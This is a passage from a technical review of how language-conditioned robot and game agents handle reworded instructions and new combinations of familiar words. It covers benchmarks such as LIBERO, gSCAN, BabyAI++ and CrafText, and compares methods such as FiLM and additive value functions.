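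A language model used earlier results to propose promising pairs of phrases, and Watts and Cui tested each phrase in 72 episodes with π0 or 50 with π0.5. They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Chance cannot explain the difference between 100% and 2% for the stove, but smaller differences are less certain. Watts and Cui tried 426 pairs with π0.5 and did not correct for the number of tests, so they expect about 21 significant results from chance alone.

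Many rewordings change the success rate by a large amount. π0 succeeded 69% of the time when told "purple eggplant goes on the sponge", but only 8% when "purple" was left out. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 19 points for π0 and 56 points for π0.5. Success was 39 points higher with the specific name "pepsi" than with "soda". The plainest phrase is not always the most reliable. In one LIBERO task, "turn on the stove" succeeded only 6% of the time, while "fire up the stove" succeeded every time.

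Colour words had no consistent effect. Adding "purple" before "eggplant" raised the score by 61 points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another. For π0, colour words tended to help with objects not named in its training language and to hurt with familiar ones. On LIBERO, adding a colour only hurt performance.

The swings also depended on whether π0.5 had been fine-tuned on the task. On fine-tuned tasks, 44% of the candidate pairs showed a significant swing of at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other tasks, which is close to what chance would produce. A language model had picked the candidate pairs as promising, so the 44% overstates how often an arbitrary edit matters.

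Watts and Cui next tested how much a user could improve performance by rewording instructions. In each of three rounds, a vision-language model wrote 16 phrasings for each task and the robot tried them all, with the scores from one round guiding the phrasings in the next. The researchers then retested the best phrase. With standard instructions, π0 scored 21 points higher on tasks whose nouns all appeared in its training language than on the other tasks. With the best phrase for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. The gain held up in layouts that were not used to choose the phrase, so it was not just lucky selection.

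They conclude that many apparent failures on new tasks are failures on particular phrases. The evidence is weaker for π0.5. Using the best phrases raised its score from 97% to 99% on fine-tuned tasks and from 52% to 66% on the rest, leaving a gap of 33 points.

### Rules for rewriting an instruction

Running dozens of trials before each request is impractical, so Watts and Cui tried to turn the results into rules that apply to other tasks. They gave a language model thousands of scored phrases and had it write ten to twenty rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Before an episode, another language model uses these rules to rewrite the user's instruction once, while the robot model stays the same.

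For π0, the test used 12 tasks that had not been used to create the rules. Some of the instructions came from people who watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult or a robot to do it. The best kind of rulebook raised success rates by four to seven percentage points from starting rates of only 23% to 26%, a relative improvement of 16% to 27%. Having a language model rephrase the requests without the rules produced part of the gain on the everyday requests, but none on deliberately convoluted ones.

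The LIBERO test used ten tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning and ten others, each with ten natural rewordings. Average success on the fine-tuned tasks rose from 93.6% to 97.8%, eliminating about two thirds of the failures, but success on the other tasks did not improve.

A few substitutions produced most of the gain. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" gained 45 points on the roughly nine phrases containing those words. If all nine were among the hundred phrases for fine-tuned tasks, this rule would account for about 4.0 of the 4.2 points. Changing "onto" to "on" and "into" to "in" gained only 2.5 points, but on about fifty phrases.

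### Is "hot plate" a rewording?

If the scene has only one cooking surface and both "stove" and "hot plate" describe it, "switch on the hot plate" has the same success condition as the training sentence, so it counts as a rewording. Kim and colleagues likewise count "cooktop" and "hotplate" as paraphrases of "stove". But "hot plate" is also new vocabulary, because it appears in none of the forty sentences in LIBERO's four main suites.

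"Hot plate" also contains the word "plate", which occurs in 14 of those forty sentences, always for a dish. An arm that went to the dish would be responding to a word it had learned, but this would lower the success rate in the same way as a failure to understand the phrase at all. The two meanings of "plate" are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since models on LIBERO-Para also did badly with object names that share no word with anything else in the scene.

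A VLA's web pretraining data probably included hot plates, so for a VLA the test measures whether the model still uses that knowledge to control the arm after fine-tuning. Results are easier to interpret when researchers score rewordings with familiar nouns separately from rewordings with new nouns.

A rewording that keeps the nouns may still change the meaning. One researcher on Li and colleagues' team, who knew the hypotheses, checked 240 rewordings that a language model had approved as equivalent and judged that 78 of them changed the task. Excluding these left every measured loss within its original margin of error. In the Goal suite, though, the rejected rewordings lowered OpenVLA's success by 55.8 points and the accepted ones by 31.8, so some of the model's apparent fragility there may be a correct response to a different request.

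### Two figures for the same loss

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) show why a small drop in performance under rewording can be a bad sign. They trained two kinds of policy, π0.5 and ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), on demonstrations of 28 simulated tasks, some for one robot arm and some for two. ACT is a much smaller network without robot or web pretraining, and they added an input to it for the instruction.

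When instructions were reworded, ACT's average success fell by 0.28 with one arm and 0.57 with two. Average success for π0.5 fell by 19.16 with one arm and 24.0 with two, though the same paper also gives its two-arm loss as 63.6%.

The text presents all of these as percentages, but they appear to measure different things. According to its caption, the summary chart shows changes in the raw success rate, averaged over tasks where the policy had succeeded at least 10% of the time. On that reading, −24.0 is a loss in percentage points on those tasks. It cannot be an average over all the two-armed tasks, because π0.5 started at an average of only 12.6% there. The 63.6% is the share of the original success that was lost across all tasks. The two figures are consistent if π0.5 started at about 38% on the tasks in the first average, since 24.0 / 0.636 ≈ 38.

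ACT's success hardly changed with the new sentences, but it also hardly changed when Morgan and colleagues gave it another task's instruction, random words or no instruction. They suspect that it ignores the instruction. With two arms, π0.5 lost 72.2% of its success without an instruction, 87.8% with another task's instruction and 91.2% with random words. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning reduced π0.5's success almost as much as removing it.

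### Why the studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that rewording instructions barely affected OpenVLA, π0 or π0.5, while Kim and colleagues found losses of 23 to 52 points in every model they tried. However, Zhou and colleagues report "severe sensitivity to even minimal instruction paraphrasing" in their introduction, which contradicts their own scores.

Part of the conflict probably comes from two models sharing a name. The original OpenVLA has published success rates of 79.2% on Goal, 84.7% on Spatial, 88.4% on Object and 53.7% on Long. These average 76.5%, exactly the score that Fei and colleagues list for the OpenVLA that lost 49.7 points when instructions were reworded. The "OpenVLA" of Zhou and colleagues scored between 93% and 99% on the same suites, which matches the scores of its successor, OpenVLA-OFT.

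The successor really is less sensitive, but mainly where it does not need the words. Li and colleagues showed this by giving each model the instruction for a different task while still counting success on the original one. A success then means that the model managed without the right instruction. They call the remainder the language share:

language share = (success with right instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with right instruction

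If a rewording does no more harm than a wrong instruction, it can cost at most the difference in the numerator. Each pair of figures below gives success with the wrong instruction, in per cent, and the change in points when the right instruction was reworded:

| Suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.4; −38.0 | 74.4; −1.0 | 72.4; −1.2 |
| Object | 1.2; −15.6 | 96.4; −1.6 | 32.0; +1.0 |
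| Long | 0.0; −19.0 | 87.0; −3.0 | 58.0; −4.0 |
| Goal | 0.0; −36.8 | 0.0; −10.4 | 0.0; −7.2 |

Rewording the instructions clearly hurt OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on the Goal suite, where the instruction alone identifies the task. Kim and colleagues built their benchmark entirely on this suite. The same models would look almost unaffected by rewording in an average over all four suites or in a test on Object alone.

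Whether a model needs the instruction depends on more than the scene. The original OpenVLA depended on the instruction in every suite, including those where OpenVLA-OFT could do without it. Both models use the same language model and were trained on the same demonstrations, but OpenVLA-OFT also receives a wrist camera's view and the arm's own position, which may help it identify the task without the instruction. Li and colleagues did not test these additions separately.

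A model can rely on the instruction and still tolerate rewording. On the Object suite, the wrong instruction cut π0.5's success from 98.0% to 32.0%, while rewording the right one did no harm. This is far better evidence of tolerance to wording than OpenVLA-OFT's small loss on the same suite, because OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96.4% of the time even with the wrong instruction.

The rewordings also differ between tests. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points when Li and colleagues reworded the instructions but kept the objects' names, and 33.2 points on LIBERO-Para, which often replaces those names. It scored even lower on LIBERO-Plus, where some instructions describe an object without naming it.

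## New requests built from familiar words

A new goal is harder for an agent than a new wording of a familiar goal, because no reward or demonstration covered the requested behaviour. For example, an agent that has never pushed the red block may have to combine "push" from some training episodes with "the red block" from others.

### A grid with missing cells

Researchers often lay out such a test as a grid, with verbs along one side and objects along the other. They train the agent on some cells and test it on the rest. Success on the untrained cells is a form of systematic, or compositional, generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, illustrate it with an example from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988): anyone who understands "John loves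 Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a grid in a world based on the game Minecraft. "Transform" meant turning an object into ice:

| | Visit | Pick up | Transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | trained | held out | trained |
| Horse | trained | held out | trained |
| Pig | trained | trained | held out |
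| Box | trained | trained | held out |
| Cat | held out | trained | trained |
| Greenbot | held out | trained | trained |

Whether an agent can fill in the missing cells depends on how it represents a request. Suppose it represents each one by a number *s* to which the verb and the object contribute separately, so that s(v, o) = f(v) + g(o). Three trained cells then fix a fourth:

s(pick up, sheep) = s(pick up, pig) + s(visit, sheep) − s(visit, pig)

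With V verbs and N objects, this agent needs to train on only V + N − 1 well-chosen cells, which is 8 of the 18 in the table. Shared verbs and objects must link these cells into one connected set. If each verb appeared only with its own set of objects, the formula could not determine the missing cells. An agent that stores an unrelated number for every pair learns nothing about the untrained cells, however many others it trains on.

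### Analogies as a training objective

Oh and colleagues pushed their agent towards the additive kind of representation. The agent saw a randomly generated world in first person and received each request as two codes, one for the verb and one for the object, so it did not yet have to read. A network turned the codes into a vector φ, which influenced how later layers processed the image. The agent first imitated specialists that had each learned one request from reward, and then continued learning directly from reward.

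The additional objective concerns only the vectors. Let A, B, C and D be requests, and let Δ(A, B) = φ(A) − φ(B). Three terms join the ordinary training loss:

L_sim = E[ ‖Δ(A, B) − Δ(C, D)‖² ], where A is to B as C is to D

L_dis = E[ max(0, τ − ‖Δ(A, B) − Δ(C, D)‖)² ], where the analogy does not hold

L_diff = E[ max(0, τ − ‖Δ(A, B)‖)² ], where A and B are different requests

The first term makes the step from "visit" to "pick up" the same for every object. The other two penalise differences smaller than a threshold τ, which the researchers set to 3. Without these two terms, the network could satisfy the first by giving every request the same vector.

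Suppose φ puts "visit pig" at (1, 0), "pick up pig" at (1, 4) and "visit sheep" at (6, 0). The first term is zero only if "pick up sheep" is at (6, 4). The agent has already learned from picking up the pig how to act when the second coordinate is 4, and from visiting the sheep how to act when the first is 6.

Oh and colleagues tested three kinds of held-out request. The scores are success rates in per cent:

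| Held-out requests | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|
| New verb and object pairs | 34.8 | 99.5 |
| "Interact with" new objects | 2.2 | 99.7 |
| New numbers of repetitions | 24.9 | 94.5 |

On trained requests, success was at least 97.5% with or without the analogies. In the second row, "interact with" meant picking up a sheep, pig or cat but transforming a horse, box or greenbot. The agent never practised this verb on the cat or the greenbot, and it could not tell from experience which group each belonged to. The analogies provided this information because the researchers applied them only within a group.

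Much of the gain therefore comes from knowledge that people supplied. Even in the first row, the analogies could involve any object, so training shaped the vectors for the held-out requests although the agent never carried those requests out. The 34.8% better reflects what this agent discovered by itself.

In a second stage, Oh and colleagues trained a controller, also from reward, to read lists of written instructions and use these skills. They trained it on lists of four instructions and tested it on lists of twenty. It completed the whole list in 75% of episodes when the instructions were familiar and 56% when they were not. If each instruction succeeds or fails independently, these rates imply success on 98.6% and 97.1% of individual instructions, so a small drop in success per instruction on new requests becomes a large drop over a long list.

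### Finding every object and lifting some

Hill and colleagues asked whether an ordinary network would generalise without an analogy objective. They trained one from reward in a simulated 3D room, with 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects. Each lifting episode had a right object and a wrong one. The agent learned to find 43 kinds of object but to lift only 31 of them. When told to lift the other 12, it succeeded almost every time. In a harder version, it learned to lift 28 kinds of object and to put 18 of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the other 10 in the right place over 90% of the time.

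Recombination was easier in the simulator than it would be in a real room. Hill and colleagues point out that the lifting motion hardly depended on an object's shape, so the agent could use the same motion to lift anything it found. A real gripper has to hold a mug and a plate differently.

They then varied the conditions of training. These are success rates on held-out requests:

| Task | Condition | Held-out success |
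|---|---|---|
| Put an object on the bed | Grid world, whole room seen from above | 0.40 |
| | Grid world, view centred on the agent | 0.60 |
| | 3D room | 0.63 |
| Find something that is not X | "Not" trained with 6 objects | 0.40 |
| | "Not" trained with 40 objects | 0.60 |
| | "Not" trained with 100 objects | 0.78 |
| Choose by colour and shape | One still picture | 0.80 |
| | Agent that moves and looks around | 1.00 |

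The putting task in this table used ten objects, but the agent was trained on putting only three of them. In the 3D room it scored 0.63, compared with over 0.90 when it was trained with 18 objects, so the number of training objects probably mattered a great deal.

Centring the grid-world view on the agent accounted for most of the difference between the flat world and the 3D room. With a centred view, an object one step to the left always appears in the same part of the image. A centred view wide enough to show the whole room gave 0.64, so the benefit did not come from the narrower view hiding parts of the room.

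In Hill and colleagues' colour and shape task, one network saw a single picture, while a nearly identical one controlled an agent. The wrong object always shared the right one's colour or shape, so neither word alone was enough to identify the right object. The agent saw each object from many angles as it moved, which works like extra training data.

Negation was the hardest case. Each room held the object to avoid and one other, so guessing would score 0.50. After training on instructions containing "not" with six objects, the agent scored 0.40 on new objects, so it tended to approach the wrong one. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five training objects.

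They also tested whether the regular structure of the instructions caused the generalisation. In a grid world with two kinds of object, the agent had to collect every object of the rewarded kind. One version of the agent was told the name of that kind, while the other had to find out by picking an object and seeing whether it was rewarded. In episodes that began with a correct pick, both versions did well above chance on new combinations of colour and shape, and both did worse than on trained combinations by about the same amount. Language was therefore not the only source of the generalisation, though the researchers do not regard the test as conclusive.

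### Learning "not" from six objects

A hundred objects may not be necessary. In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli trained agents from reward in grid worlds and found that the design of the image encoder made a large difference. In one world, where each tile measured 9 by 9 pixels, their best encoder twice reduced every 3-by-3 patch to a single position, so its output had one position per tile.

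Each test map had one rewarded object and one penalised object. Reliable instructions pointed to the rewarded object and deceptive ones to the penalised object, so an agent that follows instructions should earn much more from reliable ones. Scores were scaled so that a random walker gets 1. After training on only six objects, the agent with the matched encoder earned 2.20 from reliable "not" instructions and 0.44 from deceptive ones. An agent with the type of encoder that Hill and colleagues used earned 3.52 and 3.49. It collected objects efficiently but ignored the instruction.

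With twenty training objects, that second agent did begin to follow "not", earning 3.09 and 1.26. León and colleagues attribute this to keeping whichever version of an agent did best on a separate set of unseen objects. Results varied widely between training runs. The instructions in this world showed a picture of the object instead of its name, but the matched encoder also worked with six objects in a second world where instructions used words.

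### Separate values for the action and the object

Logeswaran, Carvalho and Lee (2023), in *Learning Compositional Tasks from Language Instructions*, put an additive rule into the part of the agent that chooses actions. Their agent worked in a simulated kitchen and learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. An interaction such as slicing a tomato consists of a verb *b* and an object *o*. The usual approach estimates a value for each pair as a unit. Theirs adds two estimates:

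Q(s, (b, o)) = f₁(b | x, g) + f₂(o | g)

Here *x* is what the agent sees, and *g* summarises the part of the instruction to carry out next. Suppose *g* is about slicing lettuce, and the agent has picked up lettuce but never sliced it. If "slice" scores 2, "pick up" 1, the lettuce 3 and the knife 0.5, slicing the lettuce has the highest total, 5. The best pair always consists of the best verb and the best object, so the agent can choose each from separate experience.

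The rule cannot raise the value of both "pick up the knife" and "slice the lettuce" at once without also raising the value of slicing the knife, so the agent has to handle one step at a time. An attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight, selects the relevant part of the instruction according to how many steps the agent has completed.

People wrote five descriptions of each of 35 tasks. Some held-out tasks paired two objects in a new way, such as a potato and a plate. Others paired a verb with an object that had never gone with it, as in slicing lettuce. All the agents below learned from reward:

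| Agent | Known tasks, new descriptions | New object pairs | New verb and object pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed summary of the sentence | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gated attention | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Attention, one value per pair | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Attention, added values | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The last two agents differ only in how they calculate the value of an interaction. They do equally well with new descriptions of known tasks, but adding the values raises success on new verb and object pairs from 0.34 to 0.91. This is strong evidence for the rule, though only in an easy set-up. The kitchen had a single layout, a perfect object recogniser identified everything in view, and the agent received a reward for each correct step. Each group of held-out tasks contained only five tasks.

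### New pairings in a description of the world

Knowledge about the surroundings can also come in new combinations. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BabyAI++*, added coloured floor tiles to a grid world. Some tiles were slippery, some reversed the agent's steps and others ended the episode. A text told the agent which colour had which effect, and the pairing changed from episode to episode. During training, the researchers left out certain pairings of colour and effect. The test included all of them, old and new, so the scores below probably understate the difficulty of the new ones. They are success rates in per cent for agents that learned from reward:

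| Agent | Go to the red ball, training → test | Put one object next to another, training → test |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 95.8 → 93.7 | 46.1 → 52.1 |
| Text appended to the image features | 96.4 → 92.3 | 42.7 → 45.9 |
| FiLM | 98.6 → 85.5 | 51.8 → 50.8 |
| Attention matching sentences to tiles | 97.5 → 94.2 | 65.4 → 68.3 |

The FiLM agent, which uses the text to rescale and shift every image feature, was the best agent in training on the red-ball task but the worst in the test, where it scored eight points below the agent that received no text. Cao and colleagues suspect that it had memorised whole sentences. The attention agent scored higher, at 94.2%, but the agent without text did almost as well, so the score is poor evidence that the attention agent understood the new descriptions. The second task is more informative, because the attention agent beat the one without text by 16 points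 in the test.

### Which combinations fail

Verb and object pairs are only one kind of recombination. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, compared several kinds with gSCAN, a grid world of coloured circles, squares and cylinders. The agent received the contents of each cell as data, without having to interpret an image, and learned from more than 300,000 demonstrations. To succeed, it had to reproduce the entire correct sequence of actions. The scores are percentages, averaged over three training runs:

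| What was new in the test | Standard network | With recombined training data |
|---|---|---|
| Only the arrangement of the grid | 97.7 | 87.6 |
| Pushing a heavy square known only from pulling | 92.5 | 86.0 |
| The phrase "yellow square" | 55.0 | 34.9 |
| A circle that is "small" only by comparison | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| A red square as the target | 23.5 | 78.8 |
| "While spinning" combined with "pull" | 22.7 | 11.8 |
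| A target to the south-west | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first row is a layout test, and every instruction in it appeared in training with more than 170 arrangements. The network passed this test easily but failed most tests of new combinations. Pushing was an exception because the network had already learned from pulling examples that the square was heavy and needed two actions per cell, and it applied this to pushing.

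Some of the partial scores may reflect guessing. When an instruction named both a size and a colour, as in "the small red circle", the grid always held two circles of that colour. The network succeeded 53% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing between them at random.

The last row tests an out-of-range target placement rather than new language, although the benchmark is best known for testing language. In training, the agent had walked south and west, but never to a target that lay in both directions. In testing, its attention was on the correct cell, and in 63% of cases it reached the right row or column, but it never completed the route.

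The second column shows results for a network trained with extra examples, which a program made by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. Swapping parts of "red circle" and "yellow square" produces "red square", so the extra examples helped greatly with red squares. They helped with nothing else, because other words in gSCAN cannot be swapped this way.

Several of these failures were due more to the 2020 network than to the task. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* that a general-purpose transformer with attention between the words and the scene did well on most of the tests and outperformed more specialised designs. The transformer still needed a surprising amount of data for such a narrow set of commands.

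### Robot models with untrained combinations

The agents of 2017 to 2023 mostly learned their few dozen words from scratch. A VLA begins with a far larger vocabulary from pretraining, but then usually learns from demonstrations that cover a small part of the grid. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, measured what follows from this. Their simulated table had four cubes and four plates in the same four colours. They demonstrated only the four pairs of matching colours, 50 times each, and tested the other twelve. The scores are percentages:

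| Model | Trained pairs, all weights tuned | Untrained pairs, all weights tuned | Untrained pairs, LoRA | Untrained pairs, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100.0 | 8.4 | 46.3 | 84.2 |
| π0 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 64.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 72.1 |

The models in the second column did worse than an arm that picked up the right cube and then chose a plate at random, which would succeed 25% of the time. In one recording from a real robot, π0.5 was told to put the blue cube on the green plate but put it on the blue plate instead.

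The demonstrations fit two rules equally well. The arm could take the cube to the plate named in the instruction, or to the plate that matches the cube's colour. A person would choose the first rule because they already know what "green plate" means, and a pretrained model might do the same if fine-tuning left its knowledge intact. LoRA, which adapts the vision-language part by training a small number of added weights, raised π0.5 from 8.4% to 46.3% but did not help the other two models.

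Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called CRAFT. It pairs an image from one demonstration with an instruction that asks for an untrained combination. It then trains the model's internal summary of the required step to produce the right movement in another recording, where someone demonstrated that step. CRAFT adds no demonstrations, so the existing ones already contained the necessary skills. On the real robot, success with untrained pairs rose from 9 of 60 trials to 43. CRAFT fell well short of solving the task when it included a third step, pressing a coloured button. With two of the eight combinations demonstrated, the three models scored between 31.9% and 62.6% on the other six, compared with about 1% or less after ordinary fine-tuning.

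Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, found a similar pattern on LIBERO. They changed one element of a training task at a time and tested models that had learned from demonstrations. Success is in per cent:

| Model | Original tasks | New destination | New target object | Unseen object | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 34.5 | 6.5 |
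| π0 | 86.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 27.0 | 0.5 |
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 28.0 | 0.0 |

Every model except X-VLA did best when the object was unseen, which is odd if the main difficulty is recognising objects. They may have done so because the unseen object stood where the old target had been, so a replayed motion could still reach it.

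Zhang and colleagues divide success into two factors:

Pr(success) = Pr(reaches the right object) × Pr(success, given that it got there)

ReGuide, a program built to raise the first factor, receives the positions of the objects and moves the gripper close to the one named in the instruction. The unchanged model then takes over. This raised success on recombined tasks by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real robot, so the models could often finish the task once the gripper was in the right place.

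Agents can fail on new combinations of object and position even when the instruction is familiar. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* describes an experiment with five objects and five regions of a table, in which SmolVLA learned from demonstrations to pick up each object in three of the regions. It succeeded in 44% of episodes with the trained pairings and 0% with the ten untrained pairings. It ended within five centimetres of the named object in 100% of episodes with trained pairings, but in only 2% with untrained pairings. It still grasped some object in 31% of the episodes with untrained pairings.

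### Does a completed grid show understanding?

One objection to all these tests is that an agent will handle the combinations left out of training if the researchers train it on enough of the others. High scores would then mostly reflect how many combinations the training data covered, and would show little about what the agent understands. Hill and colleagues concede that their results can always be described as interpolation. Their results also give the objection some support, since success with "not" rose from 0.40 to 0.78 as the number of training objects increased.

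The share of trained cells does not predict success across experiments, however:

| Test | Cells trained | Success on untrained cells |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting in the 3D room | 74 of 86 | nearly 100% |
| Minecraft verbs and objects | 12 of 18 | 34.8% |
| The same, with analogies | 12 of 18 | 99.5% |
| Putting in the 3D room, ten objects | 13 of 20 | 63% |
| SmolVLA, objects and regions | 15 of 25 | 0% |
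| π0.5, cubes and plates | 4 of 16 | 8.4% |
| The same, with CRAFT | 4 of 16 | 84.2% |

The tasks differ too much to compare all the rows precisely, but two pairs of rows share the same task and trained cells. In both pairs, a change to the training method changed success by more than 60 points. Dense coverage is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Generalisation depends on whether the agent has learned to treat the parts of a request separately, which both the data and the design of the network affect.

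Needing many examples is also weak evidence against understanding. A learner that has seen six objects could reasonably guess that "not a box" means "one of the other five". Seeing more objects makes that guess less plausible, whether the learner is a person or a network.

The objection holds against broader claims. The standard network on gSCAN could apply what it knew about a heavy square to a new verb, but it could not tell which of two circles was the small one. A high score on combining verbs with objects would not have revealed this failure. Success on a grid is evidence only about the kind of combination and the range of objects tested, and only if the agent needs every word of the instruction to act correctly in the test scenes.

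A stronger test would remove trained cells step by step, down to V + N − 1, the fewest that can still link every verb with every object. An agent that has learned verbs and objects separately should lose little, while one that relies on nearby examples should get steadily worse. Four matching pairs of cubes and plates fall below that minimum, which is seven for a four-by-four grid, but π0.5's failure there is still informative because its pretraining almost certainly included the words "green" and "plate" in many other combinations.

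## How language is joined to vision

Success on untrained combinations depends partly on where the network joins the instruction to the image. Gated attention, which did well in the Doom rooms, applies the instruction directly to the image features. Some later agents use a more general version of it, and others feed both the instruction and the image into a pretrained language model.

### Scaling and shifting the picture

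Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, proposed feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) as a way for a sentence to change how a network processes an image. One network reads the sentence *l* and outputs two numbers for each feature map *c*, a scale γ and a shift β. These apply to the value F at every position (*j*, *k*) in the map:

FiLM(F_c[j, k]) = γ_c(l) · F_c[j, k] + β_c(l)

Gated attention is the special case in which every shift is zero and every scale lies between 0 and 1. Concatenation is also a special case when the designers append the sentence's vector to the image features at every position, just before a convolutional layer. The layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, using the same weights at every position, so the sentence only shifts that sum by the same amount everywhere.

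| Method | Scale γ | Shift β |
|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | Between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Concatenation at every position | 1 | Any |
| FiLM | Any | Any |

A gate can only weaken a map, while FiLM can also strengthen or invert it. If a map is 1 at boxes and 0 elsewhere, a scale of −1 and a shift of 1 make it 0 at boxes and 1 elsewhere, so it now represents "not a box". In the network that Perez and colleagues trained, 36% of the scales were negative.

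All three methods treat every position alike, so a link between "green" and green things that the agent learned on the left of the image also works on the right. The concatenating agent in the Doom rooms had to learn the link at each position, because the layer after its flattened list had separate weights for each one. An agent with FiLM can still fail a layout test, because later layers have to turn a highlighted object into a movement and can tie that movement to the positions in training.

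Perez and colleagues trained FiLM on the correct answers to questions about pictures of simple solid shapes, with no agent involved. For familiar kinds of question, changing the formula had little effect on accuracy. It was 97.4% with the full formula, 96.9% without shifts, and 95.9% both when every scale was fixed at 1 and when scales were confined between 0 and 1. One reason may be that a shift can act as a gate, because a large negative shift pushes a whole map below zero and the network then sets negative values to zero.

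New combinations of shape and colour were much harder. In training, cubes came in four colours and cylinders in four others. When the two shapes swapped colours, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 75.6%. Part of the problem was how the network turned an unfamiliar sentence into scales and shifts. For "How many cyan cubes are there?", the researchers replaced the network's values with those for cyan spheres plus those for brown cubes minus those for brown spheres. They could do this for a third of the questions, and accuracy on those rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. Such sums partly worked here without the special training that Oh and colleagues had given their Minecraft agent.

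### Four agents in a generated world

*CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov et al., 2025) compares FiLM with three other ways of using an instruction. The agents play Craftax, a survival game with generated maps, where creatures move about and the same action can have different outcomes. Even to place a stone, an agent must first collect wood, build a crafting table, make a pickaxe and mine the stone.

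CrafText adds four kinds of instruction to the game:

- Achievement tasks ask for one or more of the game's milestones, such as crafting a stone sword.
- Building tasks ask for lines or squares of blocks.
- Localisation tasks ask for an object in a certain place, such as a table two steps to the left of a lake.
- Conditional tasks set an order, such as crafting a sword only after gathering two stones.

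The researchers defined nearly 500 goals and wrote programs that check whether the agent has reached them. GPT-4 wrote five or six wordings of each goal. The rewording test uses new wordings of training goals. The new-goal test uses goals that combine familiar objects and requirements in new ways. For example, an agent that has built squares of plants and placed stones beside lakes might have to build a square of stones.

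All four agents learned from reward. They received 1 for carrying out the instruction, plus a small bonus for reaching new milestones in the game, whether or not the instruction asked for them. They differ in what happens to the words:

- **PPO-T** passes the instruction through DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that stays frozen, meaning that training does not change it. The agent takes a single summary vector from DistilBERT and concatenates it with the image features. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, then processes both.
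- **PPO-T+** works the same way, except that GPT-4 first turns the instruction into a plan of at most five short steps. The agent receives the plan.
- **FiLM** uses the instruction to scale and shift the features at every convolutional layer.
- **Dynalang** learns to predict the images and text that will come next, and bases its actions on this model of the world.

Each agent trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor, on tasks of medium difficulty. These are the success rates:

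| Agent | Training instructions | Reworded instructions | New goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| PPO-T+ | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| FiLM | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Dynalang | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Even the scores on training instructions come from generated worlds, because CrafText creates a world at the start of every episode. Volovikova and colleagues tested each instruction in 50 different worlds. They do not say whether they kept these worlds out of training, but the game can generate so many that any overlap probably matters little. The first column is therefore closest to J₁₀ in the four-way table, and the other two are versions of J₁₁. As with the Doom rooms, the experiment has no score for familiar worlds, so it cannot measure a layout gap.

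Dynalang's average score of 0.05 for reworded instructions is probably a mistake. Its scores on the four kinds of task were 0.00, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.10, and no mix of tasks that gives PPO-T its total of 0.36 would bring their average down to 0.05. Dynalang did badly either way, perhaps because learning to predict the world takes longer than 48 hours.

The other three agents received the words in different ways, but their success fell by almost the same amount on new goals, 0.17 or 0.18. PPO-T+ led PPO-T by 0.06 on new goals, but it already led by 0.05 on training instructions. Volovikova and colleagues nevertheless interpret its score of 0.28 on new goals as a sign of effective generalisation. PPO-T+ kept 62% of its training success, FiLM 60% and PPO-T 55%. These differences are small, and there is no measure of how much the scores vary between training runs.

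Rewording the instructions, by contrast, removed the lead that plans and FiLM had on training instructions, leaving all three agents within 0.01 of each other. PPO-T+ lost the most. Volovikova and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 writes a different plan when the wording changes, so the agent receives steps unlike those it was trained on. Placing a language model in front of an agent can therefore make the agent more sensitive to wording, even if the language model interprets both versions correctly.

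The totals hide large differences between kinds of task. Each cell gives success on training instructions, reworded instructions and new goals, in that order:

| Task | PPO-T | PPO-T+ | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.55, 0.50, 0.34 | 0.70, 0.48, 0.43 | 0.76, 0.53, 0.38 |
| Building | 0.25, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.24, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.38, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Localisation | 0.33, 0.35, 0.17 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.19 | 0.29, 0.30, 0.19 |
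| Conditional | 0.15, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.17, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.07, 0.10, 0.17 |

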